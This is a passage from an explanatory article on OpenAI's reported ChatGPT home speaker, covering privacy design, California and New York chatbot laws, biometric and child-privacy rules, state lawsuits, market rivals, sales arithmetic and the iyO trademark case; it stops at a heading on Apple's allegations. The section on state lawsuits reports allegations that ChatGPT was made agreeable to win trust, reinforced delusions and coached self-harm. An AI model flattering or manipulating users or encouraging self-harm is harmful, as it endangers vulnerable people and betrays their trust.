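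Lights require less of the owner, but people overlook them. Rebecca Portnoff and colleagues tested laptop webcam lights in 2015 and found that 45% of people noticed the light while working on the computer, but only 5% did while doing a task on paper in front of it. More people might notice a brighter light on a speaker, though few would want it shining in a bedroom. Visitors who have never seen the device also won't know whether blue means recording, thinking or charging.

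Requiring confirmation before an action limits the damage that an accident or attack can do. Dots already ask before sensitive actions, and owners have to carry out the riskiest ones, such as transferring money, themselves. In ChatGPT's voice mode, people must currently approve actions on a screen because OpenAI does not support spoken approval. A speaker without a screen could send the request to a phone, which is safe but defeats much of the purpose of the product. A button on the speaker would prevent sound from a television from being taken as approval, but a child could still press it. People who approve many harmless actions every day may also stop reading the requests.

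Separate profiles could keep Ana's calendar from her guests and her sister's news out of Ana's memories. But to choose the right profile, the device would have to recognise each person by voice or face, which would require more of the data that makes people uneasy. A guest mode would be less intrusive. ChatGPT already has temporary chats, which do not create memories, and the device could switch to a similar mode whenever it detected an unfamiliar voice or several people at once. It would then be less helpful in company, because it would not save even the things its owner wanted it to remember.

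### Trust over time

Altman expects many of these worries to fade as people get used to the device. "You trust it over time," he said in November 2025, as Forlini and Herrera reported. Most people do extend trust gradually. They might let an assistant set timers before letting it read their email, and draft replies before letting it send them.

Owners can learn from experience how often the device makes mistakes they can see. If the taxi arrives at the right time thirty times, Ana has reason to rely on the device for the next one. She learns much less about privacy, because a speaker that kept recordings for too long would book taxis just as well. Her trust in the device could grow without her learning anything about where the recordings went.

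Forlini and Herrera also reported doubts about OpenAI itself. They noted that its board briefly dismissed Altman in 2023 for not being "consistently candid", and suggested that customers might hesitate to put its device in their homes. Gary Sheng, the founder of an AI agency, told them, "A beautiful object does not solve a trust deficit." Elena Wagenmans, whose company TAYA makes an AI necklace, said that people wonder whether such devices are recording them and find it uncomfortable to ask. She has a commercial reason to raise the issue, since her necklace has no always-on mode, but her point exposes a gap in Altman's argument, because a visitor such as a plumber does not have months to learn to trust the speaker.

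Outside researchers could check some of OpenAI's promises once the device is on sale. By monitoring a home network, as Dubois and colleagues did, they could see when the speaker sends data and roughly how much, including when nobody has spoken to it. They could not see how long OpenAI keeps the recordings or who listens to them. OpenAI would have to let independent auditors inspect its servers to check that.

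## Would the law treat it as a speaker or as a companion?

Owners can't inspect OpenAI's servers, so they rely partly on the law to hold the company to its promises. In California, OpenAI's duties may depend on whether the law treats the device as a companion or a speaker. The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 243* (2025), or SB 243, has regulated "companion chatbots" since January 2026, but it excludes some smart speakers. The device is not yet on sale, and no court or regulator has decided how SB 243 applies to it, so any answer for now comes from comparing the statute with press reports.

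### California's exclusion for speakers

SB 243 defines a companion chatbot as an AI system that accepts ordinary language, gives "adaptive, human-like responses" and is "capable of meeting a user's social needs". It may meet those needs by showing human-like features and being able to sustain a relationship over several interactions.

The device as reported fits this definition well. GPT-Live holds human-like conversations, ChatGPT's memory carries over between conversations, and the moving parts would reportedly make the machine seem alive. The definition depends on what a system can do, so it could apply even if OpenAI staff think of the device as a productivity computer. SB 243 excludes some productivity tools, but only if people use them for nothing else, and this device would also chat and play music.

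The exclusion for speakers covers a stand-alone consumer device that works as a speaker and voice command interface and acts as a voice-activated assistant. The device must also not "sustain a relationship across multiple interactions" or produce outputs "likely to elicit emotional responses". The American law firm ZwillGen includes both conditions in its summary, as the statute does. Another firm, Bass, Berry & Sims, omits them and says only that the law does not cover devices that process voice commands.

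OpenAI could probably meet the conditions about hardware. A camera and a motor don't seem to disqualify a speaker, because the exclusion doesn't require the device to be only a speaker. "Stand-alone" presumably means separate from a phone or computer, since almost no smart speaker works without a company's servers. The "voice-activated" condition is harder to meet because it describes an assistant that waits for a wake word, and the device would tell Ana about her delayed flight without anyone speaking to it first.

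The condition about relationships is a bigger obstacle. An ordinary speaker might remember its owner's favourite radio station, but few people would call that a relationship. OpenAI's device would reportedly study its owner's emails, observe what they do and suggest going to bed early before a morning meeting. SB 243 doesn't define "relationship", so OpenAI could argue that remembering things about an owner isn't enough to create one. That argument would be hard to defend if OpenAI's own advertisements called the device a companion.

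A court would presumably apply the condition about emotions only to what the assistant itself says or does, because a literal reading would disqualify nearly every speaker that plays music. Even under the narrower reading, the users who mourned GPT-4o are evidence that conversation with ChatGPT can provoke strong feelings. The device's movements could count as outputs too, because SB 243 defines AI partly by outputs that can influence "physical or virtual environments".

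The device would have to meet both these conditions to qualify for the exclusion, and as described it would probably meet neither. A simpler speaker that set timers and forgot each conversation would have a good claim to the exclusion. Although neither condition mentions marketing, an advertisement promising companionship would be useful evidence against OpenAI on both.

A device sold in 2027 would probably fall under a newer version of the definition. LegiScan's *CA SB867* (2026) shows that a law on toys, signed in September 2026, also amends the section containing the definition and its exclusions. CalMatters' *SB 867* (2026) still describes a companion chatbot in much the same terms but doesn't mention speakers, so OpenAI would need to check the exclusion's final wording.

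The exclusion is valuable to OpenAI because ChatGPT may well be a companion chatbot. The law firm Crowell & Moring warned in *California's Chatbot Bill May Impose Substantial Compliance Burdens on Many Companies* (2025) that the definition could cover ordinary virtual assistants. If it covers ChatGPT, OpenAI would have those duties when ChatGPT runs on a phone and could avoid them only by putting the same software in a qualifying speaker.

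### What SB 243 would require

OpenAI's central duty would be to have a protocol for preventing content about suicide and self-harm, without which it could not let the device talk to anyone. The protocol would have to include referring people who express such thoughts to a crisis service, and OpenAI would have to publish its details. From 1 July 2027, OpenAI would also have to report each year to California's Office of Suicide Prevention how often it had made referrals, without identifying anybody.

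OpenAI would have to tell all users that the chatbot is AI only if a reasonable person would otherwise think they were talking to a human. Few owners would make that mistake with a doughnut-shaped metal device. OpenAI would also have to warn users that companion chatbots may not suit some minors.

SB 243 adds duties when a company knows that a user is under 18. The company must tell the user that they are talking to AI, remind them to take a break at least every three hours, and take reasonable measures to keep the chatbot from producing sexually explicit images or encouraging sexually explicit conduct. A speaker that recognised children's voices could protect them better, but OpenAI would then know that they were under 18 and have to meet these duties, which gives it an incentive to leave the feature out.

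Under SB 243, anyone who suffers "injury in fact", meaning real harm and not just a broken rule, can sue for their actual losses or $1,000 per violation, whichever is greater, plus legal fees. A single fault that injured people in 20,000 households could cost OpenAI at least $20 million.

### Stricter rules for children in 2027

California has already replaced the part of SB 243 about known minors with Adam's Law, which Governor Gavin Newsom signed on 10 September 2026. *California enacts laws restricting chatbots and banning teens from 'addictive' social media* (Lecher, 2026) reports that OpenAI supported the law, which is named after Adam Raine, a Californian teenager who died by suicide in 2025 after receiving tips from ChatGPT. The law's text, in GovBuddy's *SB 1119* (2026), uses SB 243's definition of a companion chatbot, so a speaker that qualified for the exclusion would be exempt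 from both laws.

Most of the new duties start on 1 July 2027. The old ones appear to end earlier, because the section that deletes them has no effective date of its own and California laws normally take effect on 1 January. OpenAI has told a court only that it won't ship the device before the end of February 2027. If the device went on sale that spring, there could be several months when neither set of protections for children applied to it.

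From July, a company that allows children to use a companion chatbot must turn off memory of past conversations by default, with some flexibility for those aged 16 and 17. It must also turn off push notifications by default and set default limits of one hour per session and two hours per day. Only a parent can change these settings. The law doesn't define push notifications, so it is unclear whether the term covers a speaker that starts talking unprompted. Companies must also take reasonable measures to stop the chatbot from claiming to have emotions, flattering children excessively or encouraging them to rely on it for emotional support.

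OpenAI could bar children, as it already does with Dots, but it would still have to establish users' ages or apply the protections to everyone. California's system passes on an age range from an operating system or app store. For a shared speaker, the range would probably reflect the age of whoever set it up, even if a nine-year-old was talking to it. Treating every user as a child would solve the problem but switch off the device's memory until an adult proved their age.

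The older of New York's two laws has applied since November 2025. Its definition, in the New York State Senate's *Section 1700* (2025), is narrower than California's, as the Future of Privacy Forum's *Understanding the New Wave of Chatbot Legislation* also notes. To meet it, a system must simulate a lasting human-like relationship by remembering earlier sessions, asking unprompted emotional questions, and keeping up a conversation about personal matters, and it must do all three. A device that suggested going to bed early might not meet this definition, but one that asked its owner every morning whether they felt lonely probably would.

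OpenAI's marketing would affect whether the older New York law applies, because that law exempts a system "primarily designed and marketed" for efficiency, research or technical assistance. OpenAI could plausibly claim the exemption if it sold the device as a productivity computer, but its claim would be weak if it sold it as a companion. Without the exemption, OpenAI would need a protocol for users at risk of suicide or self-harm and would have to tell users, aloud or in writing, that they are not talking to a human. According to the text in AGORA's *New York Senate Bill S3008C ("Part U, AI companion models")* (2025), that notice must come at the start of an interaction, though no more than once a day, and at least every three hours if the conversation continues.

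The newer law, the New York State Senate's *S. 9051--B* (2026), takes effect on 1 January 2027 and has no exclusion for speakers. It covers generative AI that people can use through writing or sound and that gives ongoing, adaptive responses. Productivity tools are exempt only if they cannot respond on other subjects. In *S.9051 (Gonzalez) / A.10379A (Bores)*, the Business Council of New York State objected that an earlier draft covered voice assistants, and the final wording seems to cover them too.

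This law bans twelve features unless the company has checked that the user is an adult, and the user's own word is not enough. One banned feature is any output suggesting that the AI is a person or character that is "human, alive, or experiences human emotions". This is close to the "sense that it is alive" that OpenAI reportedly wants to create. Another is using personal matters that the user disclosed in an earlier session, so a speaker could not ask a 15-year-old how yesterday's argument with a friend turned out.

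Some of the prohibitions are less clear. Justine Gluck, an analyst at the Future of Privacy Forum, a data protection nonprofit, told Levy (2026, *New York enacts ban on 'unsafe' chatbot behavior with kids*) that it was uncertain "where ordinary conversational responsiveness ends and prohibited behavior begins." For example, the ban on implying a "professional relationship" could arguably cover any product that calls itself a personal assistant.

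| Law | Starts | Protects | Exemption a speaker might use | Enforcement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California, SB 243 | January 2026 | All users | Speakers without lasting relationships or emotional outputs | Injured users: actual losses or $1,000 per violation |
| California, Adam's Law | Mostly July 2027 | Under-18s | Same as SB 243 | Public prosecutors: up to $5,000 per affected child, or $15,000 if intentional; harmed children can also sue |
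| New York, older law | November 2025 | All users | Systems designed and marketed mainly for efficiency | Attorney general: up to $15,000 a day |
| New York, newer law | January 2027 | Under-18s | Tools that can't discuss anything else | Attorney general: up to $25,000 per violation |

Until 2031, California also bans toys that contain companion chatbots, according to the text in GovBuddy's *SB 867*. In the California State Senate's *First-In-Nation AI Toy Moratorium Moves to Governor's Desk*, the office of the senator who wrote the law says it covers toys for children under 16. A $300 metal speaker for busy adults is probably not a toy, though an edition with a cuddly Dot on the box would raise the question of whether it is one.

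LaCasse reports in *New York's governor signs youth AI chatbot safety bill* that twelve states, including California and New York, had passed some form of chatbot safety law by July 2026. Levy reported in October that Congress was doing little to regulate AI. The GUARD Act, a Senate bill introduced a year earlier, would bar companies from offering AI companions to minors.

### Faces, voices and children's data

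Privacy laws apply whether or not the device is a companion. Illinois's Biometric Information Privacy Act requires a company to inform people in writing and get a written release before it collects their voiceprint or a scan of their face geometry. People can sue for $1,000 for a negligent violation or $5,000 for a reckless or intentional one. If the speaker had face recognition and sent face data to OpenAI, a visitor such as Ana's sister would presumably have to sign a release before it scanned her face.

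Keeping the data on the device could make a large legal difference. In *Barnett v. Apple* (2022), an Illinois appeals court rejected a claim over Apple's face and fingerprint recognition because the data stayed on users' devices, under their control. But those users had chosen to turn the features on, so the ruling may not protect a company whose device scans visitors.

The federal Children's Online Privacy Protection Act requires verifiable parental consent for children under 13 if a service targets children or the company knows that it is collecting a child's data. The Federal Trade Commission has expanded its rule under the act to cover voiceprints and facial templates, and companies had until 22 April 2026 to comply. OpenAI's statement that its services are not for young children would not protect the company if it knew that a particular child was using the speaker.

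The closest precedent is a 2023 case in which the FTC and the Justice Department accused Amazon of keeping children's Alexa recordings indefinitely and failing to honour parents' requests to delete data. Amazon denied breaking the law but agreed to pay $25 million and delete some of the data. The settlement binds only Amazon, and no court ruled on the accusations. But the case suggests that regulators would look first at OpenAI's data retention, since the company keeps transcripts of voice chats until users delete them.

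The European Union's General Data Protection Regulation, which has applied since May 2018, generally requires explicit consent before a company uses face or voice data to identify someone, and an owner can't give that consent for a guest. The EU's AI Act adds rules in stages. Since 2 February 2025 it has banned AI that causes significant harm by manipulating people or exploiting vulnerabilities such as age. Since 2 August 2026 providers have had to tell people when they are dealing with AI, unless this is obvious. Stricter duties for systems that infer emotions from a face or voice were due to start the same day, but the European Parliament and the member states have backed a delay until 2 December 2027. Those duties could apply to the speaker if OpenAI designed it to judge its owner's mood from their tone of voice.

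### What the states' lawsuits mean for selling a companion

In June 2026, Florida became the first state to sue OpenAI. Eight more followed on 14 October: Arizona, Arkansas, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia. They allege that OpenAI presented ChatGPT as safe when it was giving dangerous medical advice, reinforcing delusions and coaching people to harm themselves or others. According to Newsroom America's *Eight States Sue OpenAI, Alleging ChatGPT Harms Teens* (2026), they also argue that OpenAI made the chatbot agreeable to win users' trust and then abused that trust. No court has ruled on whether these allegations are true.

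OpenAI replied that it had built "industry-leading age-specific protections" and that no system could be perfect. It pointed to parental controls and break reminders, and said it would work with states on rules for the whole industry.

AsiaOne's *States sue AI giant OpenAI, saying its popular chatbot is hurting children* (2026) reports that the suits rest on consumer protection law. Liability under such laws generally depends on whether a company misled its customers, so winning an argument about SB 243's speaker exclusion would not protect OpenAI from a similar suit over the device. Iowa's attorney general, Brenna Bird, has already accused ChatGPT of posing as users' "fake friend". Her successors could use advertisements for a companion that seems alive as evidence.

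OpenAI would need evidence for any promise that the device is good for lonely people or safe for a family. Its own tests might not help much, since GPT-Live handled emotional reliance no better than the older voice mode in realistic conversations. If OpenAI instead avoided the word "companion" and sold the speaker purely as a productivity tool, while designing it to form a bond with its owner, a state could argue that the company had hidden the feature buyers most needed to know about.

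## Why does OpenAI want a device, and will people buy it?

Selling a companion carries legal risks that OpenAI could avoid by keeping ChatGPT on phones and computers, where hundreds of millions of people already use it. But Apple, Google and Microsoft control most of those machines and have their own AI assistants. A device would give OpenAI its own way to reach people at home. It is much less certain that people will pay $300 or more for one, since several earlier AI gadgets failed.

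### A route that competitors can't close

Apple and Google decide how much an app on their phones can listen in the background, read data from other apps or control those apps. They can also charge for access. Apple's standard commission on a subscription bought inside an iPhone app has long been 30% in the first year and 15% after that, so OpenAI would receive $14 of a $20 monthly payment at first. Customers can avoid the commission by subscribing on OpenAI's website.

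These companies are also getting better at what ChatGPT does. Apple added ChatGPT to Siri in December 2024, but in January 2026 it chose Gemini models from Google, one of OpenAI's main rivals, as the basis for the next Siri. According to MacRumors, Apple is also building an AI agent that can use apps and code. Apple could give the agent deeper access to the iPhone than it allows OpenAI.

Forlini and Herrera describe hardware as a way for OpenAI to lock customers in now that it is no longer the undisputed leader in language models. ChatGPT users can switch in a minute by downloading another app, but owning a ChatGPT speaker would give them a reason to stay even if another company's model were slightly better. In a poll attached to Horne (2026), *OpenAI's first hardware device sounds half-speaker, half-robot*, 59% of 531 voters said they had moved from ChatGPT to another AI assistant, and 26%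 said they were staying. The poll suggests that leaving is easy, but the true share who have left is likely to be much lower, because the voters were self-selected readers of an Android news site and people who had left probably had more reason to vote.

A device would also let OpenAI learn more about a household, including its habits. This would make the assistant harder to replace, because a competitor's product would have to learn those habits from scratch.

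Anshel Sag, an analyst at Moor Insights & Strategy, told Forlini and Herrera that OpenAI was "being forced to build hardware" to get more control over how people use its products. He thought its biggest challenge would be making something compelling enough for people to buy. Investors will be watching too, since OpenAI filed to go public in June 2026, as Quiroz-Gutierrez reported.

None of this gives customers a reason to buy the speaker. Ana benefits from OpenAI paying Apple less commission only if OpenAI passes on the saving.

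### Couldn't a phone do this?

Sceptics can point out that ChatGPT's phone app, which includes voice conversations and Dots, already does most of what the speaker would do. The phone also has a screen and can check a fingerprint or face before a payment is approved. In November 2026, OpenAI introduced ChatGPT Wallet, which lets people approve an agent's purchases with Apple's Face ID. Someone who wants ChatGPT in the kitchen could put an old phone on a stand and leave the app open.

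Rabbit struggled to answer this objection about the r1, a pocket AI assistant it released in 2024. Soon after the release, Android Authority got the r1's software running on an ordinary Android phone. Rabbit replied that the software depended on its servers and on changes it had made to the operating system. The reply was technically reasonable but did not explain why customers needed to carry a second device.

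The speaker would be more useful than a phone in some situations. A cook with wet hands can talk to it without finding a phone, and several people can use it together. It can stay ready without Apple's or Google's restrictions on background apps. Its microphones and loudspeaker could also be much better suited to conversation across a room. However, a $50 smart speaker also has most of these advantages, so OpenAI has to offer something that neither a phone nor a cheap speaker does well. The reported candidates are a camera, movement and the ability to start conversations, though each of these would also put some people off having the device at home.

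The argument that a device would give ChatGPT more context about its user is weaker for a speaker than for a phone. Ming-Chi Kuo, an analyst who follows Apple's suppliers, argues that only a smartphone captures its user's full situation, including location, activity and communication. A speaker in the living room has no information about a meeting at the office unless it comes from a calendar or a phone. OpenAI may still have chosen to start with a speaker because it is easier to make, needs no app store, and doesn't require customers to give up a device they depend on.

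### A family of devices

The speaker would make more sense as the first of several products. According to *Not just one* (Gangwar, 2026), OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, confirmed in a July 2026 interview with the journalist Joanna Stern that the company was working on a "family of devices". He said they were "coming soon" and should be useful in people's daily lives, but would not say what form any of them would take.

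The details about the phone come from analysts and unnamed sources. In April 2026, Kuo described an "AI agent phone" that would replace separate apps with an assistant that continuously follows what its user is doing. MacRumors reports that he first expected mass production in 2028, then moved his estimate up to the first half of 2027. Although OpenAI has never sold a phone, he thinks it could ship about 30 million in 2027 and 2028 combined if development stays on track.

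MacRumors also lists smart glasses, a smart lamp and possibly earbuds, all further from release than the phone and some at risk of cancellation. Forlini and Herrera mention a pin as well. These devices could solve the speaker's main limitation, since Ana could take glasses or a phone outside and use the speaker when she got home. Owning several would also tie her more closely to OpenAI, just as an iPhone owner who buys an Apple Watch becomes less likely to switch to Android.

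A family of devices can also make the first product less attractive. If OpenAI announced a phone six months after the speaker, some customers would wait for the phone instead of buying the speaker. And if the speaker sold badly, OpenAI might drop the other devices that were supposed to make it more useful.

### Three products that people stopped using

Jibo is the closest precedent for a talking home device that moves. Its makers collected about $3.7 million in advance orders through a crowdfunding campaign in 2014, enough for roughly 7,400 robots at the campaign price of $499. They also raised about $73 million from investors. When Jibo went on general sale in late 2017, it cost $899. By then Amazon had been selling the Echo for three years, and an Echo Dot cost about $50. The Dot could also control more appliances and play more music than Jibo. Jibo's company ran out of money the following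 year, and in 2019 Jibo robots played a message telling owners that the servers the robots relied on would soon shut down.

Shoppers bought Amazon's and Google's devices instead of Jibo, even though families in Ostrowski and colleagues' study found Jibo more of a companion. Shoppers may have found the robot charming but not worth eighteen times the price of a speaker.

Humane's AI Pin clipped onto a shirt, answered questions aloud and could project text onto its owner's palm. The company, founded by two former Apple employees, raised $241 million. It launched the pin in 2024 for $699 plus a required $24 monthly subscription. Critics complained about slow performance and overheating. In August 2024, The Verge reported that Humane had shipped about 10,000 pins, and that returns since May had outnumbered new purchases. In February 2025, HP bought Humane's software, patents and other assets for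 $116 million. Humane gave owners ten days' notice that their pins would stop connecting to its servers.

The Rabbit r1 avoided some of these mistakes. It cost $199, had no compulsory subscription and sold about 100,000 units within months. Rabbit promised at launch that the device would operate apps for its owner, but at first it worked with only a handful of services, and reviewers found it unreliable even with those. Press reports in September 2024 said about 5,000 people used it on a typical day. Rabbit kept the device running and released a major software update a year later. A low price and clever publicity can evidently sell an AI gadget, but they aren't enough to keep people using it.

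### What better models would fix

Earlier devices failed in large part because they gave slow and wrong answers, and OpenAI can now do much better with GPT-Live. Dots also come much closer to what Rabbit promised in 2024. If poor software was the main reason those devices failed, OpenAI's device has a good chance of succeeding.

Other causes, such as the lack of a clear need, would remain even with a perfect model. Punto Informatico suggests that Humane and Rabbit went wrong by presenting their products as possible replacements for the smartphone, which nobody was willing to give up. OpenAI's speaker would avoid that mistake because its owner could keep the phone, but the owner would then have a free alternative to the speaker every day.

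A better model does not remove the subscription cost and may increase it, because more capable models can be expensive to run. OpenAI currently offers Dots only to paying customers. If the device depends on Dots, OpenAI will have to include their cost in the purchase price or charge owners a monthly fee. With a $20 monthly fee, a $300 speaker would cost $540 in its first year and a $400 speaker would cost $640. Existing ChatGPT subscribers would pay extra only for the hardware, so they are the most likely first customers.

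An intelligent device can also stop working if its maker ends the service. OpenAI is far larger than Jibo or Humane and is unlikely to disappear soon, but large companies abandon products too. Amazon began selling a security version of its Astro robot to businesses for $2,349 in November 2023 and disabled the robots less than a year later. It refunded the customers, but a refund would be poor compensation for somebody who had come to regard a device as a companion. OpenAI could reassure buyers by promising a minimum number of years of service, as phone makers now do with software updates.

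A better model would not have fixed the overheating either, because that is a hardware problem. A speaker has more room for a battery than a pin does, and it isn't worn against the chest, but it also has to power a camera and moving parts.

### The competition has already arrived

When OpenAI bought io in 2025, it could hope to define a new category. By December 2026, every major rival was selling a home or pocket device with a conversational AI assistant. The table compares the main ones. Amazon's prices are from launch in autumn 2025.

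| Device | Price | Camera | Moves by itself | Voice | What its assistant can do |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's speaker, as reported | $300 to $400 | Yes | Yes, in part | A more advanced GPT-Live | Control the home, answer messages, make suggestions; possibly everything Dots do |
| Amazon Echo Dot Max | $99.99 | No | No | Alexa+ | Control the home, shop, book restaurants and taxis through partners |
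| Amazon Echo Show 8 | $179.99 | Yes | No | Alexa+ | The same, with a screen |
| Google Home Speaker | $99.99 | No | No | Gemini; live conversation costs extra | Control the home, answer questions, manage lists and reminders |
| Meta Muse Charm | $299 | Two | No | Muse, at the press of a button | Take notes, set reminders, carry out tasks |
| Apple HomeView | $299 | Yes | No | Siri AI, in beta | Control the home; act across apps with a paired iPhone or iPad |

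Amazon is the hardest competitor to beat on price. Its enhanced assistant, Alexa+, is free with a Prime membership and otherwise costs $19.99 a month for full use on Amazon's devices. Amazon had sold about 600 million Alexa devices by early 2025, and most of those still in use can run Alexa+, so many households could get a conversational assistant without buying a new device. Amazon said in early 2026 that people had two to three times as many conversations with Alexa+ as with the older Alexa. This figure may overstate how useful the product is, because early users tend to be enthusiasts and a longer conversation can mean the assistant did not understand the first request.

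In 2021 Amazon also began selling a device that moves, the Echo Show 10, a $249.99 smart display that turned its screen to follow the user. The Echo Show 8 and 11, which Amazon launched in 2025, don't move. This is not a good sign for OpenAI, although turning a screen towards someone is a different aim from making an object seem alive.

Google released its speaker for Gemini in June 2026. According to Quiroz-Gutierrez, critics praised its natural conversation, especially in Gemini Live, which requires a subscription. They also found that the speaker did not respond to some questions and became confused. Google has one of the world's strongest AI models, which suggests that a good model is not enough to make a good speaker. The microphones, the smart-home connections and the software around the model also have to work.

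Meta's Muse Charm is the nearest rival to a speaker built around Dots. Meta showed it in September (Fried, 2026, *Mark Zuckerberg predicts Muse will become a "personal superintelligence" for billions*) and began deliveries on 3 December. Gizchina's *Meta Muse Charm Is Here* (2026) compares the device to a digital keychain and notes that it has a touchscreen, two cameras, a fingerprint sensor and its own 5G connection. The screen shows an animated character that represents Muse, Meta's AI agent. Owners choose its name, look and voice, according to Meta.

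Muse Charm starts listening when its owner presses a button on the side, according to a MacRumors passage quoted in *Muse Charm* (Tsai, 2026). This is less convenient than a device that is always ready, but people nearby have less reason to worry about accidental recording. The charm also goes wherever its owner goes, while OpenAI's reported speaker moves around the house. Meta sells the charm through the Muse assistant or in its own shops, according to *Meet Muse Charm, the First Device Made Just for Your Muse* (2026). Meta therefore controls both the product and much of its distribution, which is the position OpenAI wants.

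The price includes a year of free mobile service (Bell, 2026, *Meta's Muse Charm is on sale now for $299*). When the free year on Verizon's network ends, owners will have to decide whether the gadget is still worth paying for, as Park (2026) points out in *Meta Muse Charm*. Their decision will be a better test of demand than the first week of sales. OpenAI may be able to learn from it, since the free year ends in December 2027.

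Punto Informatico sees Meta as the leader in this kind of device and OpenAI, unusually, as the company that has to catch up. Meta's lead is only a few days old and exists mainly because nobody else sells anything similar.

Apple's HomeView, on sale since 13 November, costs US$299, the same as Muse Charm. It is a seven-inch screen attached to a speaker. Apple says it recognises up to six people by their faces and shows each their own messages and calendar. With a paired iPhone or iPad, Siri can also act across their apps. Apple sells HomeView in seven countries but not in the European Union, where Siri AI is not yet available (Levytam, *Apple HomeView Smart Display Now Available for $299*, 2026; The Straits Times, *Apple brings AI-powered Siri home with US$299 HomeView hub*, 2026).

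Reviewers disagree about the Apple HomeView. Wilmot (2026), in *Apple HomeView review*, calls it "so much more than just another smart display". Tom's Guide's *I tested the Apple HomeView for a week* praises its construction and sound but finds that it does less than Amazon's displays and that Siri is not as good as Alexa+. The review also criticises the lack of a physical button to turn off the camera or microphone. Apple's weak point was the assistant, despite its decades of hardware experience. OpenAI has a strong assistant but almost no record in consumer hardware.

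Apple may eventually sell a device that moves, too. It is reportedly developing a tabletop robot, but *Apple's Smart Home Roadmap Reveals HomePad, Camera, and Robot Plans* reports that the launch could slip from 2027 to 2028. The same article attributes the repeated delays of Apple's home screen to problems with the new Siri. If OpenAI does ship in 2027, it could spend a year as the only major technology company selling a moving device of this kind.

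That would help only if people want the movement. At $300 to $400, the speaker would cost three to four times as much as Google's speaker or the Echo Dot Max, and at least as much as the Apple and Meta devices, which have screens. In *OpenAI's ring-shaped smart speaker will reportedly cost between $300 and $400*, Washenko (2026) considers the price ambitiously high. MacRumors reports that OpenAI does not regard Apple's HomePod speakers as comparable products. Shoppers may still compare them, because OpenAI's device is also a speaker-sized object that plays music and answers questions.

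The most popular reader comment under MacRumors' summary rejected the idea of giving OpenAI a permanent camera in the home, and another reader said they would not accept the device even if OpenAI paid them. People who comment on an Apple news site are hardly typical customers, and many shoppers once said similar things about smart speakers. But Amazon overcame some of that reluctance with a $50 product that people could buy on impulse, and few people would buy a $350 speaker that way.

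### How many would OpenAI have to sell?

The $6.5 billion price of io gives a rough idea of the scale OpenAI needs. Suppose OpenAI sells every speaker directly at full price, with no returns or discounts. The number of speakers that would bring in the same amount of money is

*N* = $6.5 billion / *R*,

where *R* is the revenue from each buyer. At $400 a speaker, *N* is about 16.3 million, and at $300 it is about 21.7 million. OpenAI would have to sell a speaker to between 2% and 3% of the 800 million people who used ChatGPT each week in October 2025. It would also have to sell at least 160 times as many devices as Rabbit sold in the r1's first months.

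Subscriptions reduce the number. If some buyers start paying OpenAI $20 a month because of the speaker and continue for two years, each adds $480 in subscription revenue. Buyers who already subscribe add none, since they would have paid anyway.

| Assumption | Average revenue per buyer | Speakers needed |
|---|---|---|
| No new subscriptions | $300 to $400 | 21.7 million to 16.3 million |
| One buyer in four starts a subscription | $420 to $520 | 15.5 million to 12.5 million |
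| Every buyer starts a subscription | $780 to $880 | 8.3 million to 7.4 million |

The last row is unrealistic, because existing subscribers are the people most likely to buy. Owning the speaker could also lead them to keep their subscriptions longer, which would bring in $20 for each additional month. Selling 100 million devices, Altman's reported target, would bring in $30 billion even at the lower price and without any subscriptions. No new AI gadget has sold on anything near that scale.

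If each speaker cost OpenAI $200 to make, ship and support, a $300 price would leave $100, and OpenAI would need to sell 65 million to recover io's $6.5 billion price from profit. At $400, it would need to sell 32.5 million. The $200 is an invented figure that excludes the salaries of more than 400 hardware staff. However, the speaker does not have to recover the whole purchase price by itself. OpenAI paid in shares and already owned part of io, and the team it acquired could also design the rest of the device family.

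A device can sell well and still lose money, as Amazon found. The Wall Street Journal reported in 2024 that Amazon's devices business, which includes the Echo, lost more than $25 billion between 2017 and 2021. Amazon sold its speakers cheaply in the hope that owners would shop through them, but many people mostly asked for timers, music and the weather. OpenAI's higher price would reduce or eliminate the loss on each device, but fewer people would buy one.

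Conversation also costs money. At the $0.05 a minute that OpenAI charges developers for GPT-Live, an owner who talked to the speaker for ten minutes a day would use about $15 of voice service a month, not counting any work by a larger model or a Dot. An hour a day would come to about $91. Even if OpenAI's own costs are lower, a $20 subscription would leave little room for long conversations. OpenAI would profit most from customers who were unwilling to give up the speaker but rarely talked to it, and a lonely person who wanted company all evening could cost the company more than they paid.

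## Could the lawsuits delay or change the device?

Two lawsuits could affect when OpenAI's speaker ships. In one, the audio startup iyO has already stopped OpenAI from calling its hardware "io". In the other, Apple accuses OpenAI of building its hardware business on stolen trade secrets. Apple's case is the greater threat to the device because it concerns how OpenAI designs and makes its products.

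### iyO and the name "io"

iyO's planned product is a custom-fitted AI earpiece that costs $999. The company sued on 9 June 2025, less than three weeks after Altman and Ive announced that io would merge with OpenAI. Judge Trina Thompson issued a temporary restraining order against the name on 20 June, and the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, upheld it on 3 December. Thompson granted a preliminary injunction on 23 April 2026. MacTech (2026) reports that it bars OpenAI, io, Altman and Ive from using "io" for their hardware.

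Trademark law usually protects an established brand from a newcomer that trades on its reputation. iyO's case rests on reverse confusion, in which the newcomer is so much better known that customers mistake the older company for the newcomer. Someone who saw an iyO earpiece might assume OpenAI made it. iyO could then lose control of its reputation even if OpenAI never copied its product.

In a survey that iyO commissioned, 62.3% of respondents confused the two brands. Subtracting the confusion in a control group reduced the figure to 24%, which implies that about 38% of the control group were also confused. OpenAI objected that the survey never mentioned OpenAI or ChatGPT, and that more than a third of respondents had household incomes under $50,000 and so were unlikely to buy such an expensive gadget. Thompson accepted that the respondents' incomes might be a flaw but still counted the survey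 slightly in iyO's favour, noting that OpenAI had not produced one of its own.

OpenAI also argued that the injunction was unnecessary because the company had decided in February to drop the name. Thompson was not convinced. According to the April order from the US District Court for the Northern District of California, iyO had found that a company called Weynorth Limited had filed eight trademark applications for similar names, and OpenAI would not say whether it was connected to Weynorth. On the day of the hearing, OpenAI told the court that the applications had been abandoned four days earlier.

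The injunction limits only the name. OpenAI can still design, make and sell the speaker under another name. In February it had not yet created any packaging, so complying should cost it little.

iyO's newer claims could reach further. MacTech reports that on 13 March 2026 iyO added accusations of trade secret theft against the existing defendants and Tan. OpenAI asked Thompson to strike or dismiss the amended complaint, and she scheduled a hearing for 28 July, but it is unclear how she ruled. Even if the claims survive, iyO makes earpieces and Tan has told the court that OpenAI's prototype is not one, so the overlap with a tabletop speaker may be small. Techniques for handling sound or conversation could still be useful in both. The April schedule gave the two sides until 4 December to gather evidence, so a final judgment before early 2027 looks unlikely.

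### What Apple alleges

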